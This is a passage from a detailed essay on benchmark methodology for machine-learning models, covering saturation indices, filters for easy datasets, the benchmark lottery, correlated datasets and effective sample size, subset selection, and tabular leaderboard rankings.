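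Exact ties are uncommon, though. On an easy dataset with 1,000 test rows, one model might get 996 right and the other 995. Average rank and Elo both count this as a full win, the same as a 20-point lead in accuracy on a hard dataset. If the 40 easy datasets are in effect coin flips, the expected gap is still about 90 points, but chance will typically move it by 30 points in either direction. A 90-point lead would usually survive that, but the leaders of a suite are often much closer together, and then the coin flips can decide their order.

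### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard's best score s₁, its fifth-best score s₅ (both as fractions) and the number of test items n.

1. Replace n with a smaller effective size, n_eff = n^0.5. A test with 10,000 items then counts as 100.
2. Estimate the noise in the gap between the two models, known as the standard error of the difference: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ).
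3. Divide the gap by the noise: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
4. Calculate the index: exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when scores are equal and drops quickly towards 0 once the gap between them exceeds the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 and above very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

If a benchmark has 10,000 items, and the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth 0.89, the two products in step 2 are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979. Their sum divided by 100 is 0.001715, and its square root is 0.041. The gap of 0.03 is 0.72 times the noise, so the index is exp(−0.525), or about 0.59, which is moderate.

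With 500 items, the effective size is 22.4, the noise doubles to 0.088 and the index rises to 0.89. If the original 10,000 items count in full, the noise falls to 0.004, so the gap is more than seven times the noise and the index is close to zero.

| Test items | Index with n^0.5 (the default) | Index with n^1 (full weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.59 | almost 0 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

So the same two scores on the same test can indicate moderate saturation or clear separation, depending on the exponent. An exponent of 1 is standard when test items are independent. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and an exponent of 1 would have made the largest look barely saturated almost regardless of their scores.

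That reason is practical, and a statistical one is harder to find. A discount would make sense if many items were near-copies of one another, or if scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. But the right discount would then differ between benchmarks, whereas the square root always discounts large tests most, dividing 100 items by 10 and 10,000 items by 100. The usual 95% test requires a gap of at least 1.96 times the noise. At full weight, about 730 items are enough to separate scores of 0.92 and 0.89 by this test, but with the default exponent it takes more than 500,000.

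Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices matter. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the order of the 60 benchmarks they studied stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11, stayed in the same band. They add that most changes were between neighbouring bands. Their five published examples include larger jumps. The last column below applies full weight to the same figures:

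| Benchmark | Content | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index, default | Index, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Regularly updated questions | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
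| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five benchmarks change band, three of them by more than one step, but their order stays the same. The index is therefore reasonable for finding which benchmarks are most crowded at the top, but poor for counting how many are saturated. The scores also come from a single point in time, so newer models may since have closed the gap on Humanity's Last Exam or opened one on another benchmark.

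The band names can also be misleading. A gap of 1.96 times the noise corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so most of the "low" band consists of benchmarks whose first and fifth models would fail the 95% test. Humanity's Last Exam is one of these benchmarks if its 2,500 items are counted as 50.

The formula in step 2 also overstates the noise because it treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests, when they answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the models scoring 0.92 and 0.89 disagree on only 700 of the 10,000 questions, with the better model right on 500 of these and the other on 200. The noise in their gap is then 0.0026 instead of 0.0041, even at full weight. Calculating this requires each model's answers to individual questions, but leaderboards often publish only totals.

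Finally, the index does not test the second condition in the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. That is how LiveBench can have an index of 0.99 at 79% accuracy, which they describe as stagnation. Telling saturation from stagnation therefore requires looking at the scores themselves. For a fixed gap, the index is lower near 100% than in the middle of the scale, because scores near the ceiling are less noisy. On a test with 10,000 items, a three-point gap gives an index of 0.83 between 55% and 52%, but only 0.26 between 98% and 95%.

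### Sixty language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to study which benchmarks saturate. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring and recent leaderboard scores. They added others from frequently cited papers and from searches for less common types, such as multilingual tests, and ended with 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size and how its questions were made.

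The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. Full weight would lower all these values, so the 29 is better read as the result of one deliberately cautious setting than as a count of benchmarks that can no longer tell models apart. The selection of benchmarks could also bias the figure downwards, because if developers stop running a benchmark that no longer separates their models, it has no recent scores and drops out of the study.

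In a regression on nine kinds of property, age and test-set size had the most consistent associations with the index. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with larger test sets were less saturated. In the raw figures, the effect of age is modest and the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, which narrows the differences between them. Models may also have become better at the older tasks. The study can't separate these explanations because it measured each benchmark at one point in time.

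The association with size is partly built into the measurement. The index contains n, so the same five scores always produce a lower value on a larger test. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but this follows from the formula and would hold whatever the 60 benchmarks were like. A wider gap between the first and fifth models on large benchmarks would be independent evidence.

Several properties that people expect to delay saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than those with a fixed set of options. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age, a benchmark's citation count was not significantly associated with its index.

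They also found no difference between public and private test sets and conclude that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. But 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private, which is hardly enough to support a conclusion either way. One more or one fewer saturated benchmark among the four private ones changes their saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed even a large protective effect. A private test set can still keep questions out of training data, though that is a separate benefit from keeping the top scores apart.

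### Does expert curation delay saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues report that expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation. Expert curation here means that experts, rather than crowd workers or a language model, produced the questions, which is different from checking what a dataset's labels mean. They found lower saturation among expert-made benchmarks than among others of comparable age, and they name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that have stayed unsaturated despite long use.

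The groups are hard to compare because they differ in age. Crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and benchmarks made entirely by language models are mostly too recent to judge. Comparing benchmarks of similar age only roughly corrects for this, because there are just 60 in total, spread over several methods of construction. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age remains a confounding factor, and they write more cautiously in their analysis than in their abstract, saying that expert-driven design "may improve robustness".

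The examples are mixed as well. The study's expert-made category includes MATH-500, which has an index of 0.92, and GPQA Diamond, whose published top scores of 87.7% and 82.9% give an index of at least 0.8. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of challenging tasks picked from a larger collection, so its resistance may come from their difficulty rather than who wrote them. The evidence is consistent with a benefit from expertise, but the study doesn't isolate that effect.

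### The problem for small benchmarks

Careful human checking limits a benchmark's size, and smaller benchmarks give noisier scores. Under the textbook formula, separating a model at 92% from one at 91% takes about 6,000 items. On the 30 test items of the UCR archive's *Beef* dataset, a model at 92% can be separated only from models scoring below about 73%. A small test therefore stops separating its top models while they still differ considerably in ability.

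Builders can compensate for having fewer items by writing harder questions, which spread the models' scores out. At full weight, a test with a quarter of the items needs twice the gap between models to give the same index. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. But harder questions help only if stronger models are more likely to get them right. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys also lower scores, and they don't help identify the better model.

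Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, harder items or separate results for groups of items, and ask builders to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. They also suggest replacing questions regularly, although LiveBench has the highest index of their five examples despite its updates. Replacing questions prevents models from memorising the old ones, but it doesn't widen the gaps between models if the new questions are equally hard for all of them.

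### Rules that remove easy datasets

Builders of tabular dataset suites can leave out a whole dataset if it is too easy. For OpenML-CC18, Bischl and colleagues excluded any dataset that a model could classify perfectly using one feature, and any on which a single decision tree reached 100% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. They reasoned that such datasets can't differentiate most algorithms. The suite's predecessor, OpenML100, had no rule about difficulty.

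Under a limit of 100%, a dataset on which a tree gets 99.9% stays in, although models can barely improve on that score. The rule also keeps datasets that are uninformative at much lower scores. Suppose the features in a table of loan applicants are so weakly related to default that no model could predict more than 75% of the defaults correctly. If a simple model already reaches 74%, the dataset leaves as little room for improvement as one on which every model scores 99%.

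The Bayes error rate is the lowest error that any model could achieve on a task. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, criticise the single-tree rule for ignoring that this rate differs between datasets. To keep easy datasets out of their suite of 45 tabular datasets, they compared a linear model (logistic regression for classification), a neural network called ResNet and gradient-boosted trees, all with default settings. They dropped a dataset if the linear model's score was within 5%, in relative terms, of both other scores.

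For example, if the linear model scores 0.80, the network 0.83 and the trees 0.82, the network and the trees lead the linear model by less than 4%, and the dataset is dropped. If the network scores 0.86 instead, its lead is about 7% and the dataset stays, whatever the trees score. The reasoning is that boosted trees usually beat linear models on such data, so if they barely do here, both are probably close to the best achievable score.

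This is a sensible way to find datasets on which algorithms differ. Grinsztajn and colleagues needed such datasets because they wanted to explain why tree-based models were ahead of neural networks in 2022, and a dataset on which all the models tie can't help with that. Leaving out datasets that produce ties also saves a lot of computation, since tuning took about 20,000 hours of computing time.

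A tie is weaker evidence that models have reached the ceiling. Three models can also tie because they all miss the same pattern, which a new kind of model might find. In that case the dataset is stagnant rather than saturated, and the rule has removed one of the best tests for new methods. No one can measure the Bayes error rate directly on ordinary data, so a curator can't use the scores to tell whether a dataset is stagnant or saturated.

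The 5% limit also excludes some datasets on which the models' error rates differ greatly. If the linear model gets 95% right and the other two get 99%, the relative difference in accuracy is just over 4%, so the dataset is excluded. But the linear model makes five times as many errors, which would matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank.

### What is lost by choosing for difficulty

A suite without easy datasets no longer shows what people can expect from their own data. If a company has 100 prediction problems, and boosted trees beat a linear model by one point on 60 of them and by eight points on the other 40, the average gain is 3.8 points. If a curator drops the 60 problems as too easy, the reported gain is eight points, more than double the true average. Someone reading that result might reasonably replace simple models that were good enough.

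As with MulTaBench's filter, choosing datasets by running models on them can favour some kinds of model. Grinsztajn and colleagues include a dataset only if the linear model clearly loses to at least one of the other two, so a poor result for linear models on the finished suite is partly a product of the selection. The comparison between trees and neural networks is less affected, because a dataset can enter through a strong result from either. Still, if trees beat the linear model more often than the network does, more datasets will enter because of the trees. Running all the models on the excluded datasets as well would show how much this matters.

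Difficulty can also be a sign of noise. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation*, examined 60 of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18 with item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to look for wrong answer keys. They treated each dataset as an exam and up to 500 of its test rows as the questions. The probability that a model with ability θ gets a row right is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

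Here b is the question's difficulty and c is the chance of a lucky guess. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, weaker models are more likely than stronger ones to answer correctly, which usually suggests a problem with the question.

Cardoso and colleagues estimated difficulty from the results of 120 neural networks with between 1 and 120 layers, 12 common classifiers such as random forests, and seven artificial classifiers, including one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Only ten of the 60 datasets had an average difficulty above zero, the level they count as challenging. That threshold is relative to this group of models, which included no gradient-boosted trees or tabular foundation models, so even fewer datasets might be hard for a stronger group. By this measure, the rule against perfect scores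 had left many easy datasets in the suite.

The ten hardest datasets did not make a good test either. Five of them had negative average discrimination, and none of the other 50 datasets did. One of the five was *ilpd*, where the task is to tell liver patients from other people. The scoring method ranked a classifier that is always wrong above one that is always right until Cardoso and colleagues removed the rows with negative discrimination. They suspect noise or class imbalance, since more than 70% of the people in the data are liver patients. They conclude that difficult datasets are poorly suited to separating good classifiers from bad ones, but this is too strong, because the other five of the ten had positive average discrimination.

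Easy datasets were better for telling weak models from adequate ones, but they can't show which of the adequate ones is best. Cardoso and colleagues also compared rankings from all 60 datasets in the suite with rankings from selected sets of 30, and judged that half the datasets gave comparable evaluation power.

Dropping every dataset with negative discrimination would conflict with what people found by reading the sources. Two of the five, *jm1* and *blood-transfusion-service-center*, share their names with datasets in TabArena, whose curators judged these to be real prediction problems. Some real problems are hard to predict from the available data. On such a dataset, a model that mostly guesses the common answer is difficult to beat, and models that are worse overall may do better on the rare cases. Of the other datasets with the same names in both suites, *churn*, *diabetes*, *qsar-biodeg*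 and *splice* are among the 20 easiest.

TabArena has no rule about difficulty, but its curators removed many simple datasets because nobody had published them for a prediction task. Erickson and colleagues noticed that most datasets removed for this reason looked fairly easy, and that other studies had already found some of them trivial to solve. Checking what a dataset is for therefore removes some easy datasets without running any models. It keeps easy tasks that people care about, and models will nearly tie on them.

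A builder can keep easy datasets without blurring the ranking by marking them as easy and reporting results separately for the whole suite and for the harder part. Results on the whole suite show what a typical user would gain from a better model, while results on the harder part show where the models differ. The difficulty measure should come from models outside the ranking, or the harder part will favour whichever models defined it.

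## What does breadth buy, and how many datasets does a ranking need?

Removing a dataset, whether for its label, its split or its lack of difficulty, makes the average over the rest less certain. A broad suite avoids this loss, makes it harder for researchers to choose tasks that favor their own model, and leaves enough datasets to report results separately by size or field. But extra datasets can't correct a suite whose tasks are systematically wrong for its purpose, and several datasets from one source add less information than their number suggests.

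### The case for more datasets

A model rarely beats a rival by the same margin on every dataset. If the margins have standard deviation s and the datasets are independent, the standard error of the average margin over n datasets is s/√n. Halving this error therefore takes four times as many datasets.

*fNIRSAtlas* (2026) measures how the number of tasks affects a benchmark for classifying brain recordings made with near-infrared light. It compares ten models, which form 45 pairs, on 22 tasks and on random subsets of those tasks. With five tasks, a median of two pairs differed significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 on all 22 tasks. An older benchmark, BenchNIRS, shares five tasks with the new one. The ranking on those five had a correlation of 0.78 with the full ranking, but only three pairs differed significantly. A few tasks can thus put the models in roughly the right order without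 providing much evidence that one is better than the next.

A large suite also protects against cherry-picking, if everybody runs all of it. Dau and colleagues showed the danger with a deliberately silly method that threw away the first quarter of every time series before matching it to the most similar training series. In a mock paper, they reported real results on 20 datasets from the UCR archive, and the method beat matching with complete series on every one, by up to 6.8 percentage points. But on the 85 datasets in the archive before its 2018 expansion, the method won by at least one point on only 19, and on one dataset it raised the error rate by 23 points.

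For several years the archive's curators gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset, and some of those people apparently broke the promise. Dau and colleagues accept tests on a subset if the researchers explain why, for example that their method is too slow for the larger datasets. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the subset before or after seeing the results.

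Forecasting papers usually report results on three to six datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 models on 13 datasets and searched for the subsets on which each model looked best. With four well-chosen datasets, six of the models could come first and ten could reach the top three. Ten could still reach the top three with six datasets. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets but could come first on a selection of six.

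These figures describe the worst case. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, and a researcher who chose without seeing the results would rarely pick the most flattering one. More datasets also help honest researchers. Roque and colleagues estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%.

A large suite can also be used to answer narrower questions. BeyondArena gives separate results for different table sizes and kinds of split. According to *Beyond IID*, the tabular foundation models it tested were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tree-based models and conventional neural networks were ahead on larger tables, and on tasks where the test rows come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. A single average would hide this pattern. But these narrower results are less certain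 because each uses fewer datasets. If BeyondArena's 142 datasets were divided evenly into four size bands, each band would have about 35, and its average would be about twice as uncertain as the overall one.

### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can decide the winner even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers recognise a method as good only if it suits the tasks their field happens to treat as standard. To show how much rankings depend on the tasks, they used existing results from several suites to recompute the rankings on subsets of tasks.

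There are 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across these subsets, six of the more than 55 models ranked first at least once, and there were nearly 60 different top threes.

Dehghani and colleagues found the rankings on Long Range Arena just as sensitive. They compared 11 models. Leaving out ListOps, the nested calculation task, put a different model first, and leaving out the task of tracing a path in a picture put a third model first. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any single task.

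One study compared 32 models on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains. The best model was not the same across the three groups. VTAB's average score was meant to measure how well a model adapts to varied tasks, but naming a single winner hides the models' different strengths.

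How alarming this is depends on how close the models were. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on one design, and when the leading scores are nearly equal, a small change in the tasks is enough to reorder them. The result can also be read as reassuring, since about 50 of the models never came first, whichever four tasks counted. The lottery is most serious when somebody treats a narrow win as proof that one design is better, and other researchers then devote their time to it.

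Giving up standard suites would make matters worse, because researchers would no longer all run the same tests. Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, has no agreed benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues describe papers that use the same popular datasets with different test splits and metrics, and in one case two methods swapped ranks when the metric changed. They call this "rigging the lottery", though they think researchers may do it without realising. Similarly, some papers on Atari video games test on 49 games and others on 57.

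Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces the effect of chance on its ranking, but the tasks may still favour the same kind of model. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, also has eight tasks, and seven of them require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this favours models that can process the pieces together, which is often impractical at large scale. Adding more comparison tasks would make GLUE's ranking steadier, but it would still favour these models.

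### When more datasets give the wrong answer

Statisticians separate these two problems with a standard formula. Suppose the goal is to estimate model A's average lead over model B on the kind of task that the suite is supposed to represent. Then

expected squared error = bias² + variance / effective number of datasets.

Bias is the difference between the true lead and the lead the suite would show with endlessly many datasets of the same mix. Variance is the square of the spread, the standard deviation of the lead across datasets. The effective number of datasets equals the actual number when they are all independent. Breadth reduces the error from variance but not the bias.

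An invented example shows what this can mean. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on average on real prediction tasks but loses by 2 points on artificial ones. Let a broad suite have 128 datasets, 52 of them artificial, which is the proportion that Swelam and colleagues found in the UCR archive. The average lead is then

(76 × 1 − 52 × 2) / 128 = −0.22 points,

so B comes out ahead, although A is better at the real tasks. A curated suite has only 51 datasets, all of them sound. If the spread is 5 points in both suites and the datasets are independent, the results look like this:

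| Invented suite | Expected lead of A | 95% interval | Typical error | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 sound datasets | +1.00 | ±1.4 | 0.70 | 92% |
| 128 datasets, 52 artificial | −0.22 | ±0.9 | 1.30 | 31% |
| 1,280 datasets, 520 artificial | −0.22 | ±0.3 | 1.23 | 6% |

The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, measured against the true lead of 1 point. Making the broad suite ten times larger narrows its interval to a third of its width but hardly changes the typical error, because nearly all of that error is bias. The larger suite is also almost certain to pick the wrong winner, since the expected lead stays at −0.22 no matter how many datasets of the same mix are added.

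The curated suite usually ranks the models correctly, but it can't prove that the lead is real. If the measured lead is 1 point, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. To exclude zero, the suite would need about 97 sound datasets, since 1.96 × 5/√97 is just under 1. Even then, the interval would include zero about half of the time, because the measured lead varies around 1 point from one sample of datasets to another. An 80% chance of detecting the lead would require about 200 datasets. For a half-point lead, both dataset counts would be four times as large.

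Dau and colleagues suggest that with more than 30 datasets, the usual worries about standard significance tests are minor. Their advice is about whether the tests' assumptions hold, and 30 datasets may still be too few to detect a small difference. If score differences have a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference over 30 datasets is about ±1.8 points.

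By the same arithmetic, the broad suite can be the better choice. If only 23 of its 128 datasets were artificial, its typical error would be slightly smaller than that of the 51 sound ones, and its interval would be narrower. At least in this example, the benefit of more data outweighs the harm from artificial datasets unless they make up more than a third of the suite.

This comparison depends on the assumption that the artificial tasks favour the other model. If A led by 1 point on them too, the bias would vanish and the broad suite would be better, with a typical error of 0.44 against 0.70. We know what proportion of the UCR archive's tasks are artificial, but not how much bias they cause. Measuring it would require running the same models on both kinds of task and comparing the leads.

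### How many datasets is a suite really worth?

The calculation so far treats every dataset as a separate piece of evidence. If one dataset happens to suit model A, though, another from the same laboratory or of the same kind may suit it for the same reason. Let r be the correlation between the leads on any two datasets in the suite. The effective number of datasets is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, the datasets are independent and all n count. If r is 1, every dataset gives the same result, and the whole suite is worth a single dataset. Even a small correlation costs a lot in a large suite, because each dataset is paired with every other one:

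| Correlation r | 51 datasets are worth | 128 datasets are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 128 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 34 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r, where r is the correlation between datasets. At a correlation of 0.05, a suite with 128 datasets has two and a half times as many as one with 51 but is worth only about two more independent datasets. With a spread of 5 points, the interval narrows from ±2.6 to ±2.3, so neither suite could detect a 1-point lead. No suite could at this correlation, because detecting that lead takes about 97 independent datasets and the limit is 20. At a correlation of 0.01, a suite would need about 3,200 actual datasets to detect it.

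Using a single value of r is a simplification, because in a real suite most pairs of datasets may be nearly unrelated while a few groups are closely related. The UCR archive has several such groups. Three of its datasets are vital signs from the same 52 pigs, and another three record the same game controller's movement along different axes. Three more use the same recordings of five people gripping objects, labelled respectively by type of grip, person and sex. Ten consist of finger-bone outlines from X-rays. These four groups supply 19 of the 128 datasets, or 15%.

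In other cases two datasets differ mainly in their training data. *InsectEPGRegularTrain* and *InsectEPGSmallTrain* have the same test set, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

Swelam and colleagues consider a single channel of a recording a useful test for a model that accepts only one series at a time. They object to counting each channel as an independent dataset, because one problem then gets "several correlated votes" in the overall score. Rank-based significance tests also assume independent datasets, so counting channels separately makes their results look more certain than the data support.

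Suppose the leads on the ten finger-bone datasets have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The ten then provide about as much information as 1.8 independent datasets, but an average rank still counts them as ten. Swelam and colleagues did not measure the correlations, so the archive's effective number of datasets is unknown.

Forecasting has the same problem. The datasets that Roque and colleagues used include monthly, quarterly and yearly sets from each of two forecasting competitions, M3 and its successor, M4. A paper that reported results on all six would appear to have broad evidence but would have drawn on only two collections.

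The formula also applies to questions within a single benchmark, where the correlations are easier to estimate. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on recommending maintenance for industrial equipment. Its questions come from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Over 30 models, the average correlation between answers to questions from the same rule was 0.896. A model that got one question right usually got the others right too. The formula then uses the number of questions per rule in place of n in the denominator:

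1 + (45 − 1) × 0.896 ≈ 40.

Dividing by 40 reduces roughly 5,000 questions to the equivalent of 127 to 133 independent ones, depending on the model. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The benchmark's builders then compared the four closest pairs of leading models again, treating each rule as one observation, and found no significant difference in any pair.

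A plain average can count the same source twice. In VTAB, for example, two tasks use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting the objects and the other for estimating how far away they are. Curators can remove the copies, as TabArena's did with 254 alternative versions, or keep related datasets and average within each source before averaging across sources. Dehghani and colleagues describe a version of this averaging that groups datasets by domain.

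Checking where datasets come from identifies shared data, but datasets from unrelated sources can still give researchers much the same information. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compared how different mathematics benchmarks rank language models. OlympiadBench and OmniMath ranked them almost identically, with a Kendall correlation of 0.99, where 1 means agreement on every pair of models. AIME 2024 agreed less with the others, with correlations of about 0.62 to 0.71.

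Near-perfect agreement between two benchmarks suggests that running the second would add little to a ranking of those models. It does not prove that the benchmarks share data or errors, because independent tests will also agree if the models differ greatly in ability. The correlation r in the formula instead measures whether one model's lead over another departs from its average in the same direction on both datasets.

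*BenchScope* (2026) warns against saying that a model excels on six benchmarks when four of them are "echoes of a single factor". It recommends calculating the number of independent signals from the scores, because the number of task types a benchmark lists is an unreliable guide. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends combining several benchmarks that different teams built independently and that separate models well. It warns that adding noisy tasks or near-duplicates is a poor substitute.

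### Can a few datasets stand in for a large suite?

If much of a large suite is redundant, a well-chosen subset might give nearly the same ranking with far fewer evaluations. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tested this on published results from three fields: 35 classifiers on 112 time series datasets, 31 text-embedding models on 57 language tasks, and nine recommender models on 30 datasets.

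Their main method, called farthest-first, picks datasets that are as different from one another as possible:

1. Describe every dataset with a list of numbers, without using the benchmark results. For time series, these might be 22 standard summary statistics.
2. Choose the dataset farthest from the average of all the descriptions.
3. For each remaining dataset, find the distance to the nearest one already chosen. Add the dataset for which this distance is largest, and repeat until there are enough.

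They compared farthest-first with random choice and with a clustering method that groups the datasets and takes the most typical one from each group. They also tried two criteria from the theory of experimental design, which pick the datasets that would give the most precise estimates for a simple statistical model. For every subset size from 2 to 20, they repeated the selection 200 times, each time from a random 80% of the datasets, and checked how closely the ranking on the chosen subset matched the ranking on the whole suite.

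On time series, the best strategy reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking using only five of the 112 datasets, but random subsets were also quite good. Averaged over all subset sizes, farthest-first reached about 0.95 and random choice about 0.92 on time series, compared with about 0.96 and 0.93 on the text-embedding tasks. These gains are small but statistically reliable. On the recommender datasets, both methods averaged about 0.82, and no strategy beat random choice on rank correlation, though the clustering method reduced the average error in the models' ranks by about 9%.

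The researchers suggest that the numbers describing the recommender datasets, such as how many users and products each one has, don't capture what makes one model better than another on those datasets. They tested this explanation on simulated data. When the descriptions reflected what determined the models' performance, farthest-first averaged 0.97 and random choice 0.90. When the descriptions were mostly noise, the averages were 0.89 and 0.88. Choosing datasets by their differences therefore helps only if the builder already knows which differences matter.

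The number of datasets needed also depends on how much risk a researcher accepts. On time series, the successful combinations of method and description needed a median of five datasets to reach a correlation of 0.90 on average, and 11 to reach it at the lower end of the 95% interval. For text embeddings, the median rose from five or six datasets to 12. On the recommender data, no combination met the stricter standard even with 20 datasets, two thirds of the suite.

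A high rank correlation can also hide changes that matter. In a ranking of 35 models, a correlation of 0.95 can mean that a typical model is about three places from its position in the full ranking. Swapping the first two models would lower the correlation by less than 0.001, although people often want to know which model is best. Mean reciprocal rank, another of the study's measures, focuses on the top of the ranking. It gives 1 if the right model comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. On the text-embedding tasks, the version of farthest-first with the best overall correlation averaged about 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.64 for random choice and 0.69 for the clustering method, which did best.

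Small subsets are therefore useful during development for quick checks of roughly where a new model stands, but they are a weak basis for announcing a winner. With the invented spread of 5 points, the interval on five independent datasets is ±4.4 points, no matter how carefully they were chosen.

Gusev and Zaytsev deliberately selected datasets without looking at the models' scores. Using the scores can match the full ranking more closely, but the match may not last. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing a subset of tasks from agent benchmarks. A greedy method that picks tasks based on earlier results had a correlation of 0.99 with the full ranking on Terminal-Bench. When the set of agents changed, the correlation was much lower on some benchmarks, falling to 0.48 on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, and 0.56 on a web-browsing benchmark. A simpler rule,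 choosing tasks of medium difficulty, was more reliable but needs a benchmark with enough such tasks.

All of these methods are also limited by their target. Gusev and Zaytsev measure success by agreement with the full suite, so the best possible subset reproduces that suite's ranking, including its mistakes. In the invented example, a subset that matched the 128 datasets perfectly would also put B ahead of A, but with less compute. Gusev and Zaytsev's time series results come from large comparisons on the same family of archives that Swelam and colleagues criticise, and none of the selection methods involves checking what a label means.

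Farthest-first could even make the problem worse, because it starts with the most unusual dataset and then adds others unlike it. A simulated signal may well look more unusual than another set of heartbeat recordings. Researchers who want a small version of such an archive should first remove the unsuitable tasks, then measure agreement with the ranking on the tasks that remain.

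## Do curated and broad benchmarks reach different verdicts on the same models?

A direct test would run the same models, with the same tuning and metric, on both the datasets a curator accepted and those the curator rejected, then compare the two rankings. Few studies do this. The UCR audit did not, and TabArena's curators ran their models only on the 51 datasets they kept. Most comparisons between suites change several things at once, so a difference in rankings may be due to the datasets, the test split, the tuning or newer models.

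For some suites, the scores needed for a direct test already exist. TALENT's scores are public, and 39 of its 300 datasets met TabArena's criteria. A researcher could compare how TALENT's models rank on those 39 and on the other 261 without training any models. Until someone does, the evidence has to come from less direct comparisons.

### One tabular suite, several winners

Erickson and colleagues ran 16 models on TabArena's 51 datasets in three ways. The first used each model's default settings. The second also tried up to 200 random settings and kept whichever did best in cross-validation on the training data. The third, called post-hoc ensembling, took a weighted average of the predictions from several settings of the same model.

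With tuning alone, CatBoost came first, so boosted trees beat neural networks. With ensembling on the same datasets, the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (another kind of boosted tree) and RealMLP (a neural network), and CatBoost was fourth. Ensembling therefore changed the answer to whether boosted trees beat neural networks, which researchers had argued over for years.

Erickson and colleagues also found that every model did worse when they chose settings using a single held-out part of the training data instead of eight-fold cross-validation. This change shifted the ranking in favour of models that already average several predictors internally.

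CatBoost's lead under ordinary tuning is another case where curated and broad benchmarks agree. Erickson and colleagues note that it matches the result of TabZilla, a broad 2023 comparison on 196 datasets. Only 13 of those datasets met TabArena's curation criteria. The agreement is only about first place and is little evidence about how the other models rank.

Foundation models did best on small data. TabPFNv2 was built for at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features, so the comparison covers only the 33 of 51 datasets within those limits. On those datasets, it beat the other single models by a large margin. With tuning and ensembling, it also beat AutoGluon, which combines many kinds of model and had four hours per dataset.

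By 2026, NVIDIA's largest Kumo model, a foundation model, was tied for first place on the leaderboard, so in this case the verdict changed because of new models.

### Redoing published comparisons

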